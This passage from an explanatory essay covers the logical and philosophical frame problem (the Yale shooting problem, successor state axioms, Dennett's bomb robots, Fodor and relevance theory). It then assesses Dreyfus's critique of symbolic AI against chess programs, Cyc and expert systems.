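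Around 1980 researchers developed several such logics. Raymond Reiter's default logic has rules of the form "if A is established, and it is consistent to assume B, conclude C". For the chair, the rule would be that if it is blue now, and nothing contradicts its being blue after the move, conclude that it will still be blue. McCarthy's circumscription uses a predicate for abnormality. A fact is abnormal with respect to an event if the event stops it from being true, and circumscription limits abnormality to what the premises require.

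In February 1985, McCarthy wrote that he agreed with Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, that non-monotonic reasoning had "essentially solved" the frame problem proper (McCarthy 1985). By October, McDermott and his colleague Steve Hanks had written a report with a counterexample.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott chose a story with three events. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots a man, whom later writers named Fred. They wrote down four premises:

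- Fred is alive at the start.
- Whenever someone loads the gun, it is loaded afterwards.
- Whenever someone shoots Fred with a loaded gun, he is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to the shot.
- Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event remains true after it.

Readers have no doubt that Fred dies. The gun is loaded, it stays loaded because waiting does nothing to it, and the shot kills him. The only abnormality in this version is that Fred stops being alive when the gun is fired.

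But another version also fits the premises. The gun is loaded but somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot does nothing and Fred survives. No premise states that waiting unloads the gun, but none excludes it. This version also contains just one abnormality, the gun becoming unloaded, because an unloaded gun's failure to kill Fred is not abnormal.

Every version has at least one abnormality, since a gun that stays loaded produces one when it fires. Circumscription discards a version only if another has only some of its abnormalities and no others. Here each version has a single abnormality, and the two are different, so both versions survive. The logic allows only conclusions that are true in every surviving version, so the only conclusion about Fred after the shot is that he is alive or dead.

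A tie of this kind is sometimes reasonable. In a standard example from the period, Quakers tend to be pacifists, Republicans tend not to be, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The premises support both answers about whether Nixon was a pacifist, so it makes sense for a logic to draw no conclusion. In the shooting story, people see no conflict, but the logic produces one. McCarthy (1986) accepted that circumscription, with the theories then available, did not do what he wanted in such cases, and he was not yet sure whether circumscription or the theories needed changing.

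Hanks and McDermott also explained that the unwanted version comes from working backwards. If one starts at the end and assumes that Fred survives the shot, the gun must have been unloaded. If one instead starts at the beginning and assumes at each step that things stay normal, the gun remains loaded and Fred dies. The logic allows reasoning in either direction. To favor the forward direction, Yoav Shoham proposed accepting only versions in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which correctly predicts that Fred dies.

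Hanks and McDermott objected that the preference for late abnormalities suits some stories and not others. If several years passed between the loading and the shot, for example, it would be reasonable to think that someone had unloaded the gun. They had hoped for a logic that would supply sensible conclusions in any subject, but researchers were working out the sensible conclusion themselves and then adjusting the logic to produce it. "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", they wrote, meaning the rule for choosing between versions. The paper won an award at a leading AI conference, and most later writers cite a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

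The example weakened default logic less than people thought at the time. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a default about abnormality rather than the one Reiter had proposed for the frame problem. Later researchers combined Reiter's default with effects written as one-way rules. Such a rule lets a program infer Fred's death from a loaded gun and a shot, but not an empty gun from Fred's survival, which removes the unwanted version of events.

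### Reiter's successor state axioms

Other researchers looked for a solution in classical logic, without defaults. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, credits Andrew Haas with the idea of stating which actions could have caused a given change. For example, if a robot was holding something and no longer is, it must have put the thing down. So if the robot did something else instead, it is still holding the thing. One statement of this kind replaces many frame axioms.

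Reiter turned this into a general recipe, which he called "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the title of a 1991 paper. The designer writes one successor state axiom for each property. As Brachman and Levesque (2005), in the lecture slides *Actions*, present it, the axiom always has the same form: the property holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action didn't make it false. For colour, this gives:

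Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ≡ a = paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c)]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. In words, object x has colour c after an action if and only if the action was painting x colour c, or x already had colour c and the action was not painting x a different colour.

With this axiom the robot can work out the chair's colour after the chair is painted and then moved into the garden. After the first action the chair is blue, because the action was painting it blue. It is no longer red, because it was painted a different colour. The next action, moving the chair, isn't painting, so the first half of the axiom doesn't apply. The second half does, because the chair was blue and nobody has painted it another colour, so it is still blue. The robot needs only one further premise, that moving and painting are different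 actions.

The designer with 20 actions and 50 properties now writes 50 successor state axioms instead of nearly 1,000 frame axioms. The designer also writes 20 axioms giving the conditions under which each action is possible, and a routine set of statements that differently named actions are different. Adding a twenty-first action, such as opening a window, now means changing only the successor state axioms for the properties it affects, instead of writing almost 50 new frame axioms. The successor state axioms don't become very long, since each mentions only the actions that can change its property, and most properties have few such actions.

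The saving depends on what Brachman and Levesque call the completeness assumption, that the designer has listed every way an action can change the property. Reiter's logic is monotonic, so a designer who left out the vat of paint can't correct the omission by adding a sentence about it. They have to replace the colour axiom with one that mentions moving an object into paint. Until they do, the robot will deduce that a red chair comes out of a vat of blue paint still red. In default logic, by contrast, the program can withdraw a conclusion itself when it receives the new fact.

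### How far the solution reaches

Some actions do not fit Reiter's form. A tossed coin lands heads or tails, and no condition known beforehand determines which, so the designer can't complete the part of the axiom that states when the action makes "heads" true. The basic situation calculus also allows only one action at a time, so it can't represent two people lifting a table together. It can't represent gradual processes either, such as a bath filling. Brachman and Levesque note that extensions of the calculus can deal with many of its limits.

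Side effects cause a different difficulty. When the robot in the earlier example takes a cup from the cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves too. A designer can write this into the axiom for position, but if the cup stands on a tray and the tray on a trolley, the designer has to trace the whole chain. Engineers faced this problem with the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the craft in space. Flipping a switch directly changed only the switch's position, and everything else followed from the wiring and plumbing. An advisory system for it, described in 2001, checked whether the crew could still manoeuvre when several parts had failed. According to Lifschitz, its programmers used a version of Reiter's default because it let them state the direct effect of flipping a switch separately from the workings of the device.

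Even a short list of axioms may take a long time to use. To find the chair's colour after a hundred actions, a program using Reiter's axiom has to consider every action, even if none of them involved paint. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, therefore separates the representational problem, which he thinks successor state axioms solve, from an inferential one. His own axioms describe how an action changes the state as a whole, so a program does not have to carry each unchanged fact forward separately.

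Researchers disagree about whether these methods solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the logical problem "more-or-less solved" and no longer a serious obstacle, even for researchers who work strictly in logic. Gryz is less impressed and quotes Leora Morgenstern's 1996 verdict that every solution had failed in at least one respect. But both sides list much the same complications, and they differ mainly over how much a solution has to cover. For actions with known and definite effects, designers no longer have to write out the non-effects, which is what McCarthy and Hayes had asked for. The shuttle program shows that the methods also work outside toy examples.

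McCarthy (1980) suspected early on that the frame problem was part of a larger one, writing in notes for a meeting that it might be only "the left ear of the elephant". The elephant was the qualification problem, which is how to handle the endless conditions that could stop an action from working. For example, a robot can pick up a gold bar unless the bar is slippery or nailed down, or something else is wrong that nobody has listed.

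The logical frame problem therefore gives Dreyfus less support than its name and history suggest. Explicit rules can express that most things stay the same, and the attempts that failed in the 1980s failed because of the particular logics they used. But the solutions don't refute his claim that explicit rules and facts cannot capture relevance, because they start after someone has decided what is relevant. The designer chooses the properties and lists the actions or causes that can change each one, as the designer of a micro-world does. If wet paint comes off on a passing cat and no axiom mentions cats, the robot will deduce that the chair is still blue all over, and nothing in its logic will lead it to look at the cat.

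## Why do philosophers say a harder frame problem remains?

In Reiter's solution to the logical frame problem, a person decides in advance which properties and actions matter, and the robot reasons only about those. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, philosophers asked how a robot, or a human being, could manage without that help. An adult knows a vast number of things, and almost any of them could bear on what to do next, yet people usually think of the right ones within a second or two. The philosophers' frame problem is to explain how a reasoner can consider only what is relevant when anything it knows might be relevant.

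### Three robots and a bomb

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a story in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this information but never works out that pulling out the wagon will also bring out the bomb.

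R1 fails because it doesn't use a fact it has stored. Any robot will make the same mistake if it assumes that an action changes only what the action's description mentions. In Dennett's example of a midnight snack, if the plan mentions carrying the plate to the table but not the turkey on it, such a robot will conclude that the turkey is still in the kitchen.

The designers next build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before performing it. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. Its deductions are correct, and with enough time it would have reached the one about the bomb. But an action has countless irrelevant consequences, and R1D1 has no reason to consider the bomb before the walls.

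The third robot, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant and putting each one on a list, and then the bomb goes off.

R2D1's failure is the most instructive because its labels may all be correct. To label a consequence as irrelevant, it must first deduce and examine it, so it does all of R1D1's work and the sorting as well. To save time, a robot would have to leave most of what it knows unexamined, and choose the right things to leave. Dennett quotes Minsky making a similar point about logic, that adding axioms about relevance to a logical system removes none of the unwanted theorems and also produces "annoying statements about their irrelevancy."

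The robots would still have failed with better knowledge. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, such as a 0.7864 probability that the wheels will make an audible noise and a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, the old philosophical problem of how experience can justify beliefs about the future. A reasoner could have all the right beliefs about the future and still be unable to find the one it needed. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff", he writes, unless its design lets it find the right knowledge at the right time.

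McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, objected that an encyclopedia with no mechanism for using its facts would not even walk. He agreed with most of Dennett's paper but wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem in logic, and he liked McDermott's name "prediction problem" for the wider one. This usage did not catch on, and much of the later dispute comes from two groups using "frame problem" for different problems.

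### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor drew a gloomier conclusion than Dennett. Although Fodor was a founder of the modern theory that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the mind, he never thought it explained the whole mind. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he recalls that as early as 1975 he had called the theory implausible as an account of thinking that can draw on anything a person knows.

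In *Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) contrasts modules with the systems responsible for thought and for deciding what to believe. A module, such as the visual system, can use only a limited store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) compares this limitation with that of a reflex. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that the friend would never hurt you.

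A module avoids the frame problem because it has so little to consider, but deciding what to believe isn't limited in this way. With suitable background beliefs, any belief can bear on any other. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, gives an example of two seemingly unrelated facts. The result of tonight's football game is relevant to whether there is beer in a friend's fridge if the friend's favourite team was playing and the friend drinks too much whenever that team wins. Fodor thought that science works in the same way. The motion of falling objects on Earth is relevant to the motion of the planets, but nobody knew this until Newton.

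Fodor held that computation cannot explain thinking of this kind, because each step of a computation depends only on the form of the symbols it operates on. His example, from the 2000 book, is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which greatly complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. The mental sentence is the same in both cases, so its form cannot determine how much it complicates a plan. That depends on the rest of the plan. If thinking is sensitive to such relations, then this part of thinking is not computation.

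In *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, Ludwig and Schneider (2008) set out Fodor's argument in ten steps and contend that his own definitions make one premise false. The weak step is from a fixed form to a fixed effect. The digit 5 has the same form in 15 and in 51, but it contributes five to one number and fifty to the other. A pocket calculator handles both numbers correctly because it also uses the digit's position. A program could likewise add "no wind tomorrow" to each plan and calculate how much harder each had become. In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker replies that Fodor is attacking a claim Pinker never made, namely that the mind has the architecture of a Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer. The mind could be a computational system of another design.

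These objections defeat the claim that computation could never do the job, but they leave the problem of how much time it would take. A plan for getting to Chicago has only a few parts. But if every belief a person holds might bear on a decision, a reasoner would have to check them all to be sure of missing nothing, which would take far too long. The reasoner must stop at some point, and Fodor called the question of when to stop "Hamlet's problem".

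### Bananas and mandolins

A reasoner must find what is relevant fast enough, but that is only part of the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from the problem of how sentence-like representations can capture relevance at all, when what is relevant depends on the situation and has no fixed limits.

Search engines show that finding information quickly is a different problem from working out what is relevant. If someone types in "banana" and "mandolin", a search engine can find the pages that mention both words, among several billion, in a fraction of a second, because it has indexed the pages beforehand. So a system can have access to an enormous store of information and still be fast, without being a module. But a person chose the two words, and the search engine ranks its results only by their likely relevance to that query. A mind with a perfect index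 of everything it knew about bananas and mandolins would still have to work out that these, out of everything it knew about, mattered to its task.

R2D1 could, by stipulation, recognise what was relevant, but it took too long. A system can also be fast but fail to consider what is relevant. Chow imagines a person who deals with every task by considering only the top three items on a grocery list. This person will never run out of time but will hardly ever consider anything useful. Solving the frame problem therefore requires a program to answer both well and quickly.

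### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Most symbolic AI programs dealt with the problem of speed by using some version of what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program changes the database entries that an action affects and leaves the rest alone without checking them. An update therefore takes the same amount of work whether the database holds forty facts or forty million.

The obvious risk of the sleeping dog strategy is that a robot fails to update a fact that has changed. R1 made this mistake with the bomb's location, and a robot that took a cup from a cupboard without considering that there might be a spoon in it would make the same mistake with the spoon's. Fodor made the deeper objection that the strategy is empty without some idea of what counts as a fact. The strategy is sensible only if most facts stay the same when something happens, and whether they do depends on which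 facts one counts.

Fodor invented the fridgeon to make this point. A particle is a fridgeon at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time. When Fodor switches on his fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. One short logical formula can state this effect, but the example challenges the assumption that most things stay the same when someone acts. That assumption seems true if we count colours and positions but false if we count fridgeons, and Fodor wanted to know what principle entitles us to leave fridgeons out.

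Fodor borrowed the form of this puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had defined "grue" as applying to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Patrick Hayes, who had named the frame problem with McCarthy, was unimpressed by Fodor's use of the idea and wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas".

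Gryz makes the more useful criticism that we do not need invented properties to find facts that change all the time, because the locations of elementary particles already do. We ignore those locations because they are irrelevant to nearly everything we do. Fodor's question about which properties really exist is therefore just the question of which properties are relevant. This makes the fridgeon less mysterious, but it does not show that the sleeping dog strategy works, because a programmer who adopts that strategy has already decided which properties to put in the database.

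Sperber and Wilson (1996), a cognitive scientist and a linguist, explain in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* why people do not think about fridgeons. Nothing further follows from learning that a particle is a fridgeon. If we learn instead that some food has been in a refrigerator, we can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have consequences of their own. Sperber and Wilson admit that a useless theory, such as astrology, can also have plenty of consequences. They answer that evolution and learning favour concepts from theories that are roughly true, because such theories give a creature some control over its surroundings. This seems right as an explanation of why our concepts are useful, but it does not give a programmer a way to choose them.

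In 2008 Fodor added that the sleeping dog strategy requires a system to tell one situation from another, and that to do this it must already judge what is relevant. Dreyfus's regress of contexts depends on the same idea. Chow replies, much as Minsky might have, that a system could recognise a type of situation from a few simple cues and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

### Does anyone solve it?

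Unlike the robots in Dennett's story, a person would simply take the bomb off the wagon, but people miss things too. Dennett mentions people who plan how to get a piano upstairs and then run into an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suspects that we rely less on good planning than on remembered lore and frequent checks as we go.

In the 1950s, Simon had built his theory of bounded rationality on such limits. He argued that people have too little time and computing power to find the best option, so they stop at one that is good enough. Several philosophers have used this idea against Fodor. Chow reports the version by Richard Samuels, who argues that a mind can draw on anything it knows without consulting everything it knows, as long as it has heuristics that usually find a good share of what is relevant. Fodor had complained that only a complete check would guarantee the right result.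 Samuels answers that nobody has such a guarantee, and that people may well fail in just those cases where they would have to consult too many beliefs.

Fodor scornfully described the appeal to heuristics as a characteristic way "of not recognizing how serious the issues are". He objected that a limit on how much a reasoner considers does not determine which things the reasoner considers. He also argued that a mind with many heuristics must decide which one to use, then decide how to decide that, and so on. This regress is not convincing, because a simple cue could trigger a heuristic without any decision, or the heuristic could be built into the mind. His objection about the limit is much stronger, because a reasoner can follow the rule "stop when the answer is good enough" only if it can already recognise a good enough answer.

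Sperber and Wilson have the most developed reply. They begin by denying that people do what Fodor wants explained. Suppose you have invited Granny to dinner and choose osso bucco, a veal dish, because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in it. You know much more about her tastes, and she may once have said that nobody can find good veal any more. Your choice was still reasonable, even though you did not consider that. They add that if rationality required you to use all the relevant evidence in your memory, it is hard to see why it would not also require you to use everything in the library.

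They then define relevance as a balance between the benefit of a piece of information and the mental effort of processing it. The benefit is its cognitive effect, which is the change it makes to what a person believes. Their example is a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant than "You have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because it tells you more for no extra effort. It is also more relevant than a riddle which says that either you have missed the $500 prize or 49 is not the square root of 2207, but not both. Since 49 is not the square root of 2207, the riddle also tells you that you have won $500, but it takes much more effort to understand.

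A mind cannot compare every possible combination of facts to find the most relevant, since that would take more effort than it was worth. Sperber and Wilson propose that it starts with whatever is easiest to notice or recall, continues while the effects are increasing, and stops when they fall off. This also gives them an answer to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Real people have several trains of thought competing for their attention, and the most promising one wins, whereas a person with only one would have no reason to stop. The mind does not have to calculate relevance as a number, because it only needs to sense whether effects and effort are rising or falling. They concede that such a mind would pursue some useless thoughts for too long and abandon some excellent ones too early, as they think human minds do.

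This is a good account of when to stop, but it works only if what comes readily to mind tends to be relevant. Sperber and Wilson argue that it does, because evolution has made us notice sudden noises, moving objects and faces, and because memory keeps together facts that are likely to be useful together. For example, seeing a snake brings to mind what we know about snakes. But they say they have no theory of memory of their own, so they leave open how memory comes to be organized this way.

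Chow's analysis centres on that arrangement. He distinguishes several problems called the "frame problem", and he thinks that people do not solve the one that worried Fodor most, which is how to know what is really relevant. We cannot make sure that we have missed nothing, and in daily life we rarely try. The number of hairs on Caesar's head when he died might bear on next year's economy, for example, and nobody could find out. People do solve the problem of storing knowledge so that quick, fallible methods usually find something helpful. Chow compares this to looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a bookcase of several hundred books. A quick search under Doyle will find it if the books are shelved by author, but no clever search method will do much good if they are in random order.

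Samuels, Sperber and Wilson, and Chow therefore all conclude that people do not meet Fodor's standard. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* similarly argues that Fodor relied on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy.

### Fodor and Dreyfus

Fodor and Dreyfus agreed that symbolic AI could not explain how people find what is relevant, but they drew different lessons. Fodor still believed that thinking is inference from a person's beliefs. He saw no way to explain such wide-ranging inference as computation and knew of no better theory, so he concluded that we lack a theory of thought. In 1983 he wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" in studying thought and the forming of beliefs. In 2000 he still held that "we deeply do not understand" these processes.

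Dreyfus rejected the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour and blamed the frame problem partly on it, as Wheeler (2008) explains in *Cognition in Context*. If skilled action is not inference, a person making a sandwich has no list of facts to search and needs no rule for ignoring most of them. Gryz therefore says Dreyfus saw the frame problem as a pseudo-problem created by a mistaken model of intelligence.

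Dennett thought the problem was "everyone's problem", and his midnight snack example shows why Dreyfus could not simply dismiss it. Dennett would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the beer explosive. Such information must therefore be able to influence him before he acts, whether or not he infers anything from it. Dreyfus may be right that the process is not inference, but he would still have to explain how it works.

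## How well did the critique fare against the programs of Dreyfus's lifetime?

The results of AI programs up to Dreyfus's death in 2017 test his critique separately from the philosophical arguments about what any reasoner would have to do. These results differ sharply between chess, where the board and the rules fix everything that could matter, and common sense, where nothing sets such limits.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

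In 2017 Dennett told the BBC that Dreyfus had said computers would never play good chess because they couldn't have intuition. Twenty years earlier *Newsweek* had reported him saying that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, trace the *Newsweek* story to one sentence in his 1965 report. Dreyfus had written that a ten-year-old novice beat a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves in October 1960, and journalists turned the result of that one game into a prediction.

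In 1997, the day after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, Dreyfus said in a television appearance with Dennett that he had always held that a computer could in principle play world-champion chess, because chess is a formal game. The 1965 text partly supports this. Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem if its data and rules are explicit, and that for games like chess his point was "only a practical objection". But he also listed chess and Go as "uncomputable games". He expected digital computers to improve little at such activities, and wrote that significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". So he never said that computers could not play good chess, but he gave his readers reason to think that the programs of 1965 were close to their limit.

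At MIT, Richard Greenblatt was writing a chess program called MacHack, which the Computer History Museum's *Greenblatt, Richard oral history* (2005) puts at the level of a good high-school player. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, to play it, and Dreyfus lost in 37 moves. A computing newsletter printed the game, adding only Dreyfus's own remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting anything.

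### Nim and the three ways to play

Martin and Williams reconstruct the reasoning behind the word "uncomputable". As they read him, Dreyfus thought a machine could master a game by searching every line of play to the end, by using a mathematical shortcut, or by following heuristics taken from expert players. He believed none of these would work for chess.

Exhaustive search is hopeless in chess. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, and that a machine checking one every microsecond would need about 10<sup>90</sup> years.

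The game of nim shows what a shortcut looks like. Two players take turns removing matches from several rows. A player may take as many as they like, but only from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows have three, four and five matches. The program writes each number in binary, as a sum of fours, twos and ones, and counts the 1s in each column:

| Row | Fours | Twos | Ones |
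|---|---|---|---|
| 3 matches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 matches | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 matches | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The program needs to leave an even number in every column. Only the twos column is odd, so it takes two matches from the row of three, which leaves rows of one, four and five. Any move by the opponent changes only one row, so it makes at least one column odd, and the program can always make the columns even again. If the opponent takes the whole row of five, for example, the program takes three from the row of four. That leaves two rows of one match each, so the opponent has to take one and the program takes the last. A machine called Nimrod played this way at the Festival of Britain in 1951, without looking ahead.

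Nobody has found such a shortcut for chess, although, as Papert pointed out, nobody has proved that there isn't one.

The remaining option was heuristics, the rules of thumb that good players use. Shannon had suggested that a program could use them to examine forceful moves in depth and ignore pointless ones, but he noted that they hold only "other things being equal". Dreyfus argued that much of an expert's skill lies in knowing when to break such rules, and that experts could never state this know-how as further rules.

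### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue also had a resource not on this list, a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position on the board matched one in these games, the program looked up which moves the grandmasters had made, how often, how strong the players were and who had won. It then gave a bonus to the moves that had done well. Its designers called this the "extended book". Sometimes the record was so clear that Deep Blue moved without searching. Martin and Williams argue that the machine was using the experts' know-how without anyone stating it as rules. Dreyfus had considered only the rules that experts could give and had overlooked the record of their moves.

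The point is a good one, but the extended book covered only about the first thirty moves of a game and was not the main reason for the victory. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built the machine, list it as one of five factors, along with a special chess chip, many processors working in parallel, a search that followed some lines further than others, and a complex formula for evaluating positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. IBM had also hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on the machine's chess knowledge, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*.

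Dreyfus's reasoning therefore had a larger gap than the one Martin and Williams describe. Chess may well be uncomputable in the sense that no machine can work out perfect play, but a program doesn't need perfect play to beat the champion. It only needs to search a little further ahead than its opponent and evaluate the resulting positions fairly well. A machine that is bad at zeroing in on good moves can compensate by checking an enormous number of moves.

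Later programs learned to zero in as well. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which appeared a few months after Dreyfus died, started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. It used a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. It beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero learned without grandmaster games, so human know-how is not essential to playing chess at this level. Its success does not count against claim A, which concerns explicit rules and facts, because nobody wrote down rules for choosing good moves. It does refute the idea that mastering chess would require something other than a digital computer.

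### The state of a field and its limits

Papert had anticipated much of this in 1968. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* he complained that Dreyfus collected the technical difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs and declared them obstacles for all possible programs. Most of the programs came from an anthology published in 1963, and some had probably played badly because of programming errors. Dreyfus had also noted that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block. Papert replied that the engineers had knowingly chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and that they had cut the time to a tenth while Dreyfus's article was in press.

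He also accused Dreyfus of ignoring quantities. Dreyfus had explained the success of draughts programs by saying that a machine can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Even with only five options at each move, there are 5<sup>20</sup> sequences, or nearly a hundred trillion, and a computer that examined one every microsecond would need about three years to choose a move. The draughts programs must therefore have succeeded in some other way, and Dreyfus had not shown that chess was different in kind.

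If Dreyfus accepted that MacHack was a significant advance, he had put AI's limit in the wrong place. If he denied it, he was using "significant" to mean something beyond most people's ability, so researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence weren't deluding themselves.

Papert distinguished limits that no finite machine could overcome from shortages of theory, money and skilled people. He thought an intelligent system would have to contain a great deal of knowledge, so he blamed slow progress mainly on the shortages of money and people. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related criticism in his review of the 1972 book for The New York Review of Books. He had little interest in the old failures and thought Dreyfus's general arguments left the issue open. He added that Dreyfus seemed to demand that machines always be as intelligent as people sometimes are. Dreyfus conceded in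 reply that a catalogue of failures does not prove intelligent machines are impossible, but he insisted that the optimists still had to show how a program could either represent the human context or do without it.

McCarthy explained the slow progress differently. In *Reply to Dreyfus's* (McCarthy, 1986), he accepted Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's history as roughly correct, but objected that it left out his own programme for giving computers common sense. He had expected the programme to be difficult when he proposed it in 1958, so he did not take decades of slow work as a sign that the approach was wrong.

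By 1992, Dreyfus had become more careful about what the record could prove. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called symbolic AI a "degenerating research program". The term comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, and Dreyfus used it for an approach that starts with impressive results in a limited area and then stalls on problems that resist its methods. He wrote that this did not make symbolic AI impossible, and that nobody had proved it was. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a symposium to the book, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1996), with five reviews, including one by McCarthy, and a response. One of the reviewers, Collins (1996), in *Embedded or embodied?*, accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions as valid, although he found three faults in the book.

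### Cyc

Dreyfus recognised in 1992 that critics could dismiss his talk of degeneration as a report on the mood of the field. To answer them, he had to explain why one project, Cyc, would fail. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had begun Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. Lenat agreed that AI had stalled for lack of common sense, but he thought the remedy was to write the missing knowledge down. He wanted to record millions of facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, for example that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. He hoped that with enough of these facts, the program could learn the rest by reading books and articles.

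Lenat gave Cyc a 60 per cent chance of success, but many of his colleagues were less hopeful. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), Dennett reported that the project would take centuries of one person's work and that most leading figures in AI doubted it would teach them anything about the mind. But he thought the only way to find out was to build it.

One of Lenat's own examples shows why he wanted so many facts. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", readers take "it" to be the dog. If the second sentence is "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", they take "it" to be the window. Lenat hoped to settle such cases with facts about dogs, glass and people. Dreyfus thought readers settle them by imagining what it would be like to be Mary, which draws on their feelings and their experience of moving about among things.

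Dreyfus's second objection was about speed. More facts give a program more to search, whereas people who know more about a subject usually find it easier to think of what is relevant. Lenat proposed adding knowledge about which facts to use when, but Dreyfus replied that this would only add more facts to search. An index can keep the search fast, as it does for a search engine, but it doesn't solve the relevance problem. Lenat also divided Cyc's knowledge into "micro-theories", each suited to certain contexts, but this division raises the regress of contexts again.

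Dreyfus's third example was giving presents. In a society described by the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, someone who receives a gift must give one in return, but returning an identical gift at once is an insult. People who have grown up with the custom know when the moment is right. They can even invent a new kind of gift or a new occasion for giving one, and others will see that it was appropriate. Dreyfus argued that a program relying on a database of existing customs could not recognise such an innovation as appropriate.

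Lenat moved Cyc into its own company in the 1990s and led it until he died in 2023. By then its staff had entered tens of millions of statements, and the company had sold applications in particular subjects. But Cyc never reached Lenat's goal of a program that could learn general knowledge by reading.

Cyc's history is the best evidence for Dreyfus's diagnosis from his lifetime. Papert could say that hardly anyone had put much work into the early programs, but nobody could say that of Cyc. But Cyc's history doesn't show which of Dreyfus's objections was right. Common sense may be a kind of know-how that no one can write down as facts, or there may be too much of it to enter by hand.

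### Experts and their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers avoided common sense by building expert systems, programs that applied rules obtained from specialists in a narrow field. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought these programs would usually fall short of the specialists, and they based this on an account of how people acquire a skill. It has five stages, which they illustrated with chess:

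1. A novice applies strict rules to features that anyone can identify, such as the number and value of the pieces.
2. An advanced beginner also notices things that depend on the position, such as a weakness on the king's side.
3. A competent player chooses a goal and looks for whatever is relevant to it.
4. A proficient player sees at once what matters in a position, for example that White must attack on the king's side, but still has to work out how.
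5. An expert sees what to do as well.

If this is right, specialists who have to explain their work to a programmer will fall back on rules they no longer use, and the resulting program will be competent at best. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, believed that people keep following such rules unconsciously, as when they tie their shoelaces. Dreyfus answered that this is like saying a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

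The brothers had some evidence that expert play does not depend on deliberate reasoning. In *Mind over Machine* they described an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The addition must have left him little attention for working out moves ahead.

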